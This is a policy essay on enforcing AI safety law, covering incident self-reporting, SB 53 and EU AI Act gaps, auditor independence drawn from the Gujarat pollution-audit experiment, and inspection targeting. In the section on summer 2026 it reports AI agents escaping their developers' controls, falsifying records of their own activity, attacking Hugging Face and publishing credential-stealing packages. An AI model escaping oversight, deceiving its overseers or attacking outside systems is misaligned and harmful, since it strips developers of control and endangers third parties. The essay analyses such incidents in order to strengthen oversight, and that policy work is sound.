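A good reason to keep incident reports confidential is that companies may otherwise not send them. In a theoretical paper, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell suggested giving violators who report themselves a guaranteed penalty equal to, or slightly below, the average penalty they should expect if they kept quiet.

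If a concealed violation has a 10% chance of being discovered and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. A company that cares only about money will report the violation if reporting costs less than that. If reporting costs only slightly less, the penalty still deters violations almost as much as before, and the regulator can focus its searches on companies that haven't reported.

Whether the offer works therefore depends on the chance of discovery. If those who stay silent are very unlikely to be caught, the expected fine is close to zero, and even a large discount won't persuade anyone to report.

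Bad publicity makes companies less willing to report. Suppose that news of an incident would cost the company $5 million in lost business, whether it reports the incident or someone else exposes it. With full immunity from the fine, reporting costs $5 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of $6 million (the lost business plus a $1 million fine) times the chance of discovery, or $0.6 million if that chance is 10%. The company would come forward only if the chance of discovery were above 83%. A confidential report avoids the $5 million loss, so it can be worth making even when discovery is much less likely. But the public then learns less, and the state has to do more of the checking itself.

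Some evidence from outside AI supports the theory. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites that could report their own breaches of environmental law. Sites were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection, and if the government offered immunity from prosecution for what they reported. The study was not randomized, so inspectors may have chosen sites that already had more to report.

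### The break-ins of summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these incentives. Some of OpenAI's escaped agents had falsified records of their own activity. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. None of these incidents triggered a duty to report in California, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and an attack on a company's computers fits none of them easily. Two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third requires harm that meets the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

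The falsified records might seem to fit the fourth category, but a company has to judge for itself whether the risk increased enough. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state maintained the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. The gap was partly deliberate, since the amendments that cut SB 53's maximum fine also restricted some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

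In Europe, the duty to report was uncertain for different reasons. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", which lawyers tend to read as physical damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. It is also unclear how far the duty covers a model that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the attack.

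OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Theory would predict this difference if OpenAI thought the Hugging Face attack was more likely to come out. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so silence would have been pointless. But these are only two cases, and uncertainty about the law could also explain the difference.

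In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to watch those models for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an agent that escapes and is stopped before it reaches anyone's data. Under a later state executive order, N-9-26, officials must recommend a wider definition that includes loss of control.

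The Institute for Law & AI has proposed broader amendments. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as any theft of unreleased model weights, any model's escape from their controls and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not it caused harm. A company could no longer avoid reporting an escape by deciding that it didn't increase the risk enough. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, because SB 53 now applies only to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and smaller models may soon be just as capable.

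A wider duty won't bring in many more reports if nobody can discover the incidents that companies leave out. The maximum fine for failing to report is still $1 million, and if an escape harms no outsider, there is no victim to reveal it. The most useful proposals therefore make concealment riskier. The institute proposes letting the state demand records and testimony, examine a developer's systems with outside experts, and require the company to keep evidence of an incident for five years. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

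The institute suggests that the EU protect companies from sanctions for incidents they report themselves, as aviation regulators do. Where incidents are unlikely to be discovered, this would weaken deterrence only slightly, because companies already expect almost no punishment. For the same reason, it would prompt few additional reports unless the AI Office also got better at finding concealed incidents. The protection should cover the incident but not a false or incomplete account of it.

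### Delay, liability and lost contracts

A company that skips a safeguard to release a model sooner could be punished with a delay. If skipping the safeguard saves four weeks and *a × d* is 0.5, the regulator has to keep the model off the market for more than eight weeks, assuming each week is worth the same to the company. A delay is much easier to set than a fine because the regulator doesn't need to know how much money a week is worth.

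The EU already has a version of this power. Before it opens formal proceedings, the European Commission can order urgent measures that keep a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. An order issued before release may remove all of the gain. But a mistaken order would keep a useful model from customers, so regulators may hesitate to use the power unless the danger is serious.

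Liability, the duty to compensate victims, is not capped at $1 million. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, but other California laws, including the one on false advertising, may still apply to what a company publishes. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a developer can face more than SB 53's penalties. But liability applies only after someone has been harmed and can prove who caused it, so it gives a developer little reason to fear skipping a test if nothing goes wrong. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth.

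Large customers could also refuse to buy from a developer that fails an audit. A lost government or bank contract could easily cost more than a state fine, and the customer wouldn't have to win in court. But a customer that has built its systems around one company's models may be reluctant to leave, especially when there are few alternatives. The threat is more believable if the contract states which audit findings allow the customer to cancel.

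### Could heavy penalties make companies promise less?

The main objection to raising fines is that developers write many of the promises for which a state could fine them. A higher fine increases what a precise promise could cost them, which makes a vague one more attractive. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and some developers have already weakened theirs.

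Disclosure has the same problem. California requires developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. A heavy penalty for bad results would give it another reason to do so.

Legislators could address much of this by making penalties depend on what the company did wrong. California's maximum fine is currently the same for breaking an ambitious promise as for concealing an incident. A company that misses a demanding target and promptly says so should pay little or nothing, while one that hides an incident or falsifies a result should face a fine linked to its turnover. The law would also have to set minimum tests and reports that a company couldn't remove from its framework. Developers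 would then risk less by making precise promises and have more reason to disclose when they break them.

This approach follows from the theory of self-reporting, but no known experiment has tested it on companies that write their own safety rules. It depends on legislators updating the minimum as models change. If they don't, a company could meet every fixed requirement and still promise nothing useful about the newest dangers.

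## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A heavy penalty won't deter violations if auditors leave them out of their reports. Auditors have a reason to do that when the company they audit chose them, pays them and can replace them next year. The six companies that signed the White House accord are about to hire auditors on roughly these terms.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment that changed the auditing rules for about half of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other experts repeat a sample of their measurements. False reports fell by about 80%, and the plants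 then polluted less.

### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with the board's inspections, ordered the plants most likely to pollute to have a yearly audit. Each plant in the study's category hired a private firm to do the audit. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

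The court had set rules meant to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor who filed a false report.

These safeguards didn't work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported. The board trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

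### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues drew lots among plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. After they had removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 233 were in the new system and 240 in the old one. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the new system had these parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
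- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The pool held money raised for the study, so the plants did not pay for these audits.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges could not audit plants of this kind themselves, so they weren't the auditors' competitors.
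- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

The researchers scored each auditor's accuracy by taking the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant, dividing it by the usual spread of readings for that pollutant, and averaging the results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000, but the bottom quarter earned a third less per audit than the top half.

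Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor the board's treatment of the plants. Like the holes that Olken's engineers dug in the Indonesian roads, these checks therefore let the researchers measure honesty in both groups without relying on the auditors.

### Readings just below the limit

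The clearest signs of cheating were in the readings for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot that leave a boiler's chimney. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% had readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

The auditors probably invented numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. If the plants had adjusted their equipment to only just comply, the back-checks would have clustered below the limit too. The auditors even reported some very clean plants as only just compliant, perhaps because making up a passing figure was cheaper than measuring a good one.

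Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-checks in the old system were within the limit, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system reduced the gap by 23 points, to about five.

These figures give a rough idea of the detection probability. In the old system, about 44% of readings broke the limit and auditors disguised about 29 of those 44 percentage points, so their reports revealed only a third of the violations. In the new system, about 38% of readings broke the limit and auditors disguised about five points, so they revealed roughly six violations out of seven. The auditors had the same instruments under both systems, but in the new one they were more willing to report what the instruments showed. They still misreported some readings, placing 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

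About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison if different kinds of plants had failed to file in each group. Filing rates did not differ significantly between the groups, and when the researchers adjusted for the plants' characteristics, the share of false reports still fell by 19 percentage points.

### The same auditors under both systems

The same audit firms reported higher pollution at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them. Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself because some worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. This comparison matters because auditors volunteered for the new system, with more applying than the researchers needed, and the honest ones might have been keener to join.

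The same firms that told the truth at one plant were certifying false readings at another, so a firm's honesty depended heavily on who had hired it. This weakens the case for trying to solve the problem by admitting only reputable auditors.

### Why the plants polluted less

The researchers surveyed the plants about six months after the last audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reductions. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It had used such penalties in the year before the study, when it cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

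An honest report therefore reached somebody who could close the plant. The experiment gives much less reason to expect an honest report to have an effect if it goes only to a committee of the audited company's board.

### Which part of the package mattered?

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the flat fee, the back-checks or the bonus. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Their reasoning is easier to follow with a simple condition. An auditor who cares only about money will report a violation honestly if

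*b × L > R*

where *R* is what the auditor gains by being lenient, such as a renewed contract, *b* is the chance that a back-check exposes the false report, and *L* is what the auditor then loses.

Suppose leniency will win an auditor $2 million in future business (*R*), and exposure would cost $12 million. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the expected loss is $120,000 and the auditor does better by lying. If back-checks raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $2.4 million and the auditor does slightly better by being honest. But if leniency also attracts other clients and *R* rises to $5 million, the back-checks are no longer enough. Random assignment removes most of *R*, because a plant that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one with more work. Without back-checks, though, the plant could still bribe the auditor. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even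 an honest auditor may skip the measurements.

The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year. They also cite Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky's study of Buenos Aires hospitals, in which higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when audits were reasonably likely. Paying AI auditors well would probably do little by itself. A regulator that adopts only one part of the Gujarat package can't assume it will get the 80% reduction, or any particular fraction of it.

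*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer account for the study's funder, recommended that the board assign auditors at random every year, hire outside experts for back-checks and set fixed payments. The board adopted part of this advice in 2015, when it began assigning auditors at random. No known study has measured whether reporting stayed honest after the researchers left.

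### Is Gujarat a special case?

Well-known firms have faced the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, which were small firms whose reports attracted little public attention. A well-known AI auditor might be more careful because missing a disaster would ruin it, but most false approvals never lead to a disaster. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Günter Strobl and Han Xia on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences between the agencies may have contributed, but it would still be unwise to assume that the conflict of interest only affects audits of Indian factories.

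The research supports a fairly strong inference that an AI developer that can choose and replace its auditor will tend to get a more favourable report than one that can't. How much more favourable is unknown, and the 29% and 80% figures don't carry over to AI.

### Who hires the AI auditors now?

The published terms of the White House accord don't restrict a company's choice of auditor or stop it from changing auditors later. In Illinois, SB 315 makes developers responsible for yearly audits from 2028, so they will most likely choose and pay the auditor, much as the plants did. Outsiders will at least be able to compare different auditors' published reports.

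California's SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In September 2026 the state enacted two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

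The registry must exist by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which assess the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). CalMatters summarised a version of AB 1405 in June, before the governor signed it. Under that version, a state agency could investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them for prosecution.

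These rules resemble the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certificates and could lose them for lying. A registry can exclude people who don't know how to test a model, but it won't expose a false report unless somebody repeats some of the auditor's work. Auditors will also still have a reason to write false reports if developers hire them.

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in the California Assembly, a bill that would take the choice of auditor away from the largest developers. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes "state-assigned embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for the most advanced models. The summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators or who could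 remove them. If the company could remove them, they would not be much more independent than evaluators it had hired itself.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can replace the auditor? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat's new system | The researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Not the plant | The plant and the regulator |
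| White House accord | The company | The company | The company, as far as the published terms go | A committee of the company's board |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Most likely the developer | Most likely the developer | Most likely the developer | The developer, which publishes a redacted version |
| California AB 1, if enacted | The state | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |

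AB 1 has a better chance of passing than most new bills. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general is a formal co-sponsor and that the bill follows the recommendations of a recent report by the governor's administration. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reads AI bills closely, strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. The idea of embedded evaluators also has support in the field. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

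Embedded evaluators are at greater risk of losing their impartiality than Gujarat's auditors, who visited for three days a year. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who has lunch with the safety team every day will learn things that no visitor would, but may also start to see a release date the way the team does. The state could reduce the risk by moving evaluators to another company every two or three years and barring them for some time from working at a company they have evaluated. Under both rules, the state would lose some of the knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide.

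### Licensed verifiers and what they earn

Many proposals for AI would let developers keep choosing their own auditors. The state would set a level of safety and license private verification organisations, which would compete to certify that developers meet it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* lists several versions, including the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, and a pilot in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five verifiers whose certificates would help a company in court.

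Supporters of licensing argue that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their tests faster, and that competition should reward the verifiers with the best methods. Whether competition improves the audits depends on who the customer is. Gujarat's audit firms also competed, but their customers were the plants, which wanted a cheap report that showed compliance. AI Frontiers objects to the proposals on this ground, since developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

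A government could change what verifiers earn without changing who hires them. *Both Eyes Open* (Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, 2023) examines this using an evolutionary game theory model in which companies and private regulators gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs. It first considers paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, and finds that this can easily fail.

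Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $1 million and the bounty is $10 million. The evaluation is worth doing only if the company has more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Once thorough evaluations have deterred most companies from being unsafe, there are too few bounties to cover the costs. The regulators then cut back on them, and the companies notice and become reckless again.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government rewards a private regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. A regulator evaluating a safe company then doesn't lose money by finding nothing. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked similarly, because an auditor earned it by agreeing with the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

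Vigilant incentives work only if somebody finds the violations that auditors miss. If developers break few rules, a lazy auditor will seldom miss anything and will be hard to tell from a diligent one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give AI auditors a test model in which it had hidden a dangerous ability, and withhold part of the fee from any auditor who failed to find it. This would test an auditor's skill and effort, but probably not whether the auditor would report a fault when doing so might offend a client.

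### Insurers, inspectors and an oversight board

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay when the model does harm, while an auditor paid a fee does not. The developer could still choose its insurer, but a lenient one would lose money.

Insurance works best for harms that are fairly common and small enough for the insurer to cover. An insurer can't lose more than it owns. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but an insurer with $5 billion of capital has an expected loss of only $50 million and might set its premium and safety demands accordingly. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate the odds from. Insurance could therefore improve checks for everyday faults, such as agents that damage customers' files, but it is a weak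 substitute for audits of the dangers that safety frameworks mainly cover.

Public inspectors avoid the conflict of interest because the company neither hires nor pays them. They carried out the Indonesian road audits, which reduced theft, and the EU's AI Office can also carry out its own evaluations. But the AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and governments struggle to match the salaries developers pay. Public inspections may also have little effect. Gujarat turned to private auditors because its own inspections seemed to have failed, and doubling the number of inspections in a parallel experiment did not significantly reduce pollution.

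The United States chose to supervise financial auditors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a non-profit corporation has decided who may audit companies listed on the stock market, investigated auditors and fined them. In the condition above, this raises *b* and *L* but leaves *R* mostly unchanged, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not include this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

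None of these alternatives has randomized evidence comparable to Gujarat's. A combination looks most promising for AI. A small public body would assign private auditors and check a sample of their work. This would use the specialists' knowledge, need far fewer officials than a full inspectorate, and prevent the developer from choosing its own auditor.

### What could go wrong with assigned auditors?

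Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of them work for the developers. Assigning auditors doesn't make this shortage worse, since the same auditors would be available either way. A fixed fee that covers the full cost may attract more auditors, and in Gujarat such a fee drew more applicants than the researchers could use. But those applicants were existing, certified firms, whereas training an AI evaluator takes years.

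More seriously, the shortage weakens enforcement, because a regulator with only four competent audit firms will hesitate to expel one, and the firms will know it. The regulator would then have to rely mostly on lesser penalties, such as withholding part of the fee or publishing the auditor's mistakes.

Developers may object that an auditor who audits them one year and a rival the next could pass on trade secrets. This can also happen when developers choose their own auditors from the same small pool. The usual protections would help in both cases: the auditor works on the developer's premises and computers, signs a confidentiality agreement, and sells no consultancy to other developers. A developer should also be able to object to an auditor over a specific conflict of interest, with the public body deciding whether to draw another. But the developer should not have an unlimited veto, because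 it could then keep refusing auditors and in effect choose its own.

Random assignment could also send an expert on cyberattacks to judge a company's tests for biological weapons. Mismatched expertise mattered less in Gujarat, where about nine in ten plants that filed reports were textile plants and every auditor measured the same list of pollutants. For AI, the lottery could pick the lead firm, which would then hire specialists for each danger from an approved list. The developer could usefully advise on what kinds of specialists the work requires, as long as it didn't name the people.

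Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade association, opposed California's two auditor laws because they create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. The association has a point about cost, because six developers could each end up with four auditors, one for each of three states and one for the EU. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's assigned auditors, but they should not accept an audit from a state that lets the developer choose its auditor.

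### A minimal version for six developers

Gujarat's package would need some changes to work with six developers and, say, four audit firms.

Each year a public body would choose each developer's lead auditor by lottery, so that a firm gains no extra work by being lenient. No firm would have more than two developers at once or keep the same one for more than three years. With so few companies, the lottery would not produce useful statistics about which auditors are best.

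All six developers would pay into a common fund. As an invented example, if a thorough audit costs $4 million, the fund could pay a flat $4.5 million for each, or $27 million for all six. Back-checks might add $3 million, for a total of $30 million, or an average of $5 million per developer. The public body should estimate the real cost before it sets the fee. In Gujarat, low audit prices were a sign that auditors were not doing the work. An AI audit priced below the cost of the computing power and staff time for its tests would be a sign of the same problem.

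A government institute or university team that sells no audits would then repeat a fifth of each auditor's checks, chosen at random after the auditor had reported. If the auditor had examined 20 claims, the team would recheck four. An auditor who had approved one false claim would have a 20% chance of being caught, and one who had approved three would have about a 51% chance.

The bonus needs the most care. Gujarat ranked its auditors against each other, but with four firms one will always come last, even if all four are accurate. It would be fairer to hold back part of the fee, say $1.5 million, and pay it unless the back-checks find a serious omission. An auditor would then lose an average of 0.2 × $1.5 million, or $300,000, for one false approval. If it would also lose a place on the panel worth $5 million in future profits, the average loss would be $1.3 million. The bonus should depend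 only on facts that a second team can establish, such as which version of the model a test covered, because an auditor who loses money over a matter of judgement will learn to write whatever the back-checkers are likely to think.

Finally, the report would go to a regulator and the developer at the same time, as it did in Gujarat. Otherwise the developer could make the wording more favorable before the regulator read it.

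The accord's signatories could adopt most of this without waiting for a law. They will have hired their own auditors by the end of December, but they could agree that an outside body will choose the next ones and pay them from a common fund. If they won't give up the choice, they could at least let a second team repeat a sample of the auditor's checks and publish how often the two disagree. We can't tell from the Gujarat study how well these back-checks work when the client still picks the auditor, but they would show whether the auditors' reports deserve any trust.

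## Should audits be random, targeted or on fixed dates?

An auditor whom the developer can't choose or dismiss still has to make separate decisions about whom and what to inspect, when to do it and how much notice to give. A regulator could choose companies by lot and give them a month's notice, or it could choose the company it suspects most and arrive unannounced. People who call for "random audits" often don't make clear whether the targets or the dates should be random.

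Inspectors seem to achieve more by going where problems are likely than by choosing sites at random, although they need good information to choose well. Unpredictable visits worked better than predictable ones in randomized experiments on Indian roads and in Chilean fish markets. Whether to announce what inspectors will examine is mostly a theoretical question, and the answer depends on the size of the penalty.

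### Workplaces chosen by lottery

The US workplace regulator OSHA and its state partner agencies oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Between 1996 and 2006, California's agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some of its inspection targets from workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 eligible firms that were not chosen. The inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

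Cal/OSHA ran the lottery, but the researchers picked the comparison firms afterwards, matching them by industry, region and number of employees. This makes the evidence slightly weaker than a comparison of everyone who entered a draw. Unlike Olken's road experiment, which mainly measured the effect of the threat of an audit, the study measures only what happened at inspected firms, so it can't show whether the threat of an inspection made other firms safer.

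The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims rather than from the firms' own logs. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often find a firm's log incomplete and order the firm to keep a fuller one, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. If a regulator starts auditing AI developers and reported incidents rise in the first year, the developers may simply be recording more of them.

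*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examined whether OSHA could improve on random selection. It studied a federal programme in which OSHA allocated some inspections at random. The programme concentrated on workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%.

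Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting those workplaces, and nearly as many by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries. The second rule is much easier to follow because the regulator only has to predict injuries, not how much an inspection would reduce them. Unlike the 9%, which comes from the lottery, the doubling is a calculation about rules that OSHA didn't use.

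### Why extra inspections barely helped in Gujarat

Random inspections achieved much less in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's pollution board, which also took part in their experiment on auditors. According to J-PAL, the sample was 960 heavily polluting plants. A lottery gave 481 of them at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. Officials continued to choose which of the other 479 to inspect.

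The plants in the first group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits, yet they complied only slightly more. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the board also became no better at identifying extreme polluters, with emissions five times the limit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) attribute this to the board's existing focus on the worst plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they inspected half of them less than once a year and visited those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Officials saved most of the costly penalties for extreme polluters, so a plant somewhat above the limit could get extra visits, and even a citation, without losing much. The lottery raised the audit probability in the expected-loss formula mostly for plants that faced a small sanction. The researchers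 estimated that the average inspection in the lottery group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that an inspection assigned by the board's officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This ratio depends on their model of how plants and officials behave. They also concluded that the board had poor information about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

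The Californian lottery may have worked better because it covered only dangerous industries, and because employers save money when fewer workers get hurt. Levine estimates that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. A plant that installs a filter gets no comparable saving. Among AI developers, random checks are therefore more likely to help with faults that a company would want to fix anyway, such as weak protection against theft of its own models. If a safety measure only costs the company money, extra checks need to be backed by penalties.

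### Targeting within a company

A regulator that audits every frontier developer still has to choose which models, claims and decisions to examine. The OSHA results suggest starting where a failure would do the most harm. An auditor with 20 claims to check should spend more time on whether a model can help build a biological weapon than on whether a policy document appeared on time.

The danger of targeting audits by risk is that most of the information about risk comes from the developer. OSHA had this problem when it used reported injury rates to choose which firms to inspect. According to a researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, some of the firms it visited followed every rule despite their high injury rates. OSHA also missed dangerous firms that had reported their injuries inaccurately or had so far avoided injuries by luck. If auditors skip every model that a developer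 rates as low-risk, the developer has a reason to give its models low ratings.

The auditor should therefore choose some checks by lottery, say four of the 20. These could find problems nobody suspected, and would also test the regulator's judgement. If the random checks uncover serious faults as often as the targeted ones over several years, the regulator is no better than a lottery at finding them. Researchers could work out how OSHA and the Gujarat board should choose their targets only because some inspections were random.

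### Drunk drivers and fish sellers

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized crackdown on drunk driving at 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Police there had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. They chose the three best places to catch drunk drivers in each station's area. A lottery then assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the best place, as far as possible on the same day of the week. Another 72 moved their checkpoints among the three places on random days, and 76 held none. A separate draw set the number of checkpoints per week, so stations that moved their checkpoints did not hold many more than stations that kept them in one place.

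During the crackdown and the 90 days after it, accidents at night fell by 35% around the stations with moving checkpoints. The fall around stations with fixed checkpoints was much smaller and could easily have been due to chance. In their abstract, Banerjee and colleagues attribute reductions of 17% in accidents and 25% in deaths to moving checkpoints, but in their detailed results these figures are averages for both kinds of checkpoint.

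Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Police there caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks passed, while the number stayed steady at moving checkpoints. In a final check on the next-best roads, police caught no more drunk drivers around stations that had used fixed checkpoints than around stations that had held none, so drivers hadn't simply switched to those roads. The researchers' model suggests that drivers tried the third road, where they least expected to meet police.

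Fish sellers in Chile adapted too. Chile bans sales of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015 the national fisheries service sent inspectors to outdoor markets, where anyone caught selling hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment on 106 "circuits", groups of sellers who move together between markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 circuits chosen by lottery. They visited 39 on a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine, and 44 on days that changed from week to week. People working for the researchers posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

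The table compares each kind of check with no checks, and the last column tests the gap between the two kinds.

| Outcome | Predictable checks | Unpredictable checks | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road accidents at night, Rajasthan | About 8% fewer, not statistically significant | 35% fewer | 0.01 |
| Road deaths at night, Rajasthan | About 22% fewer, not statistically significant | 36% fewer | 0.49 |
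| Stalls selling hake, Chile | 6 percentage points fewer, not statistically significant | 19 percentage points fewer | 0.04 |

Sellers in Chile also found ways to get past the inspectors. Some hid the hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish from August, an excuse inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks.

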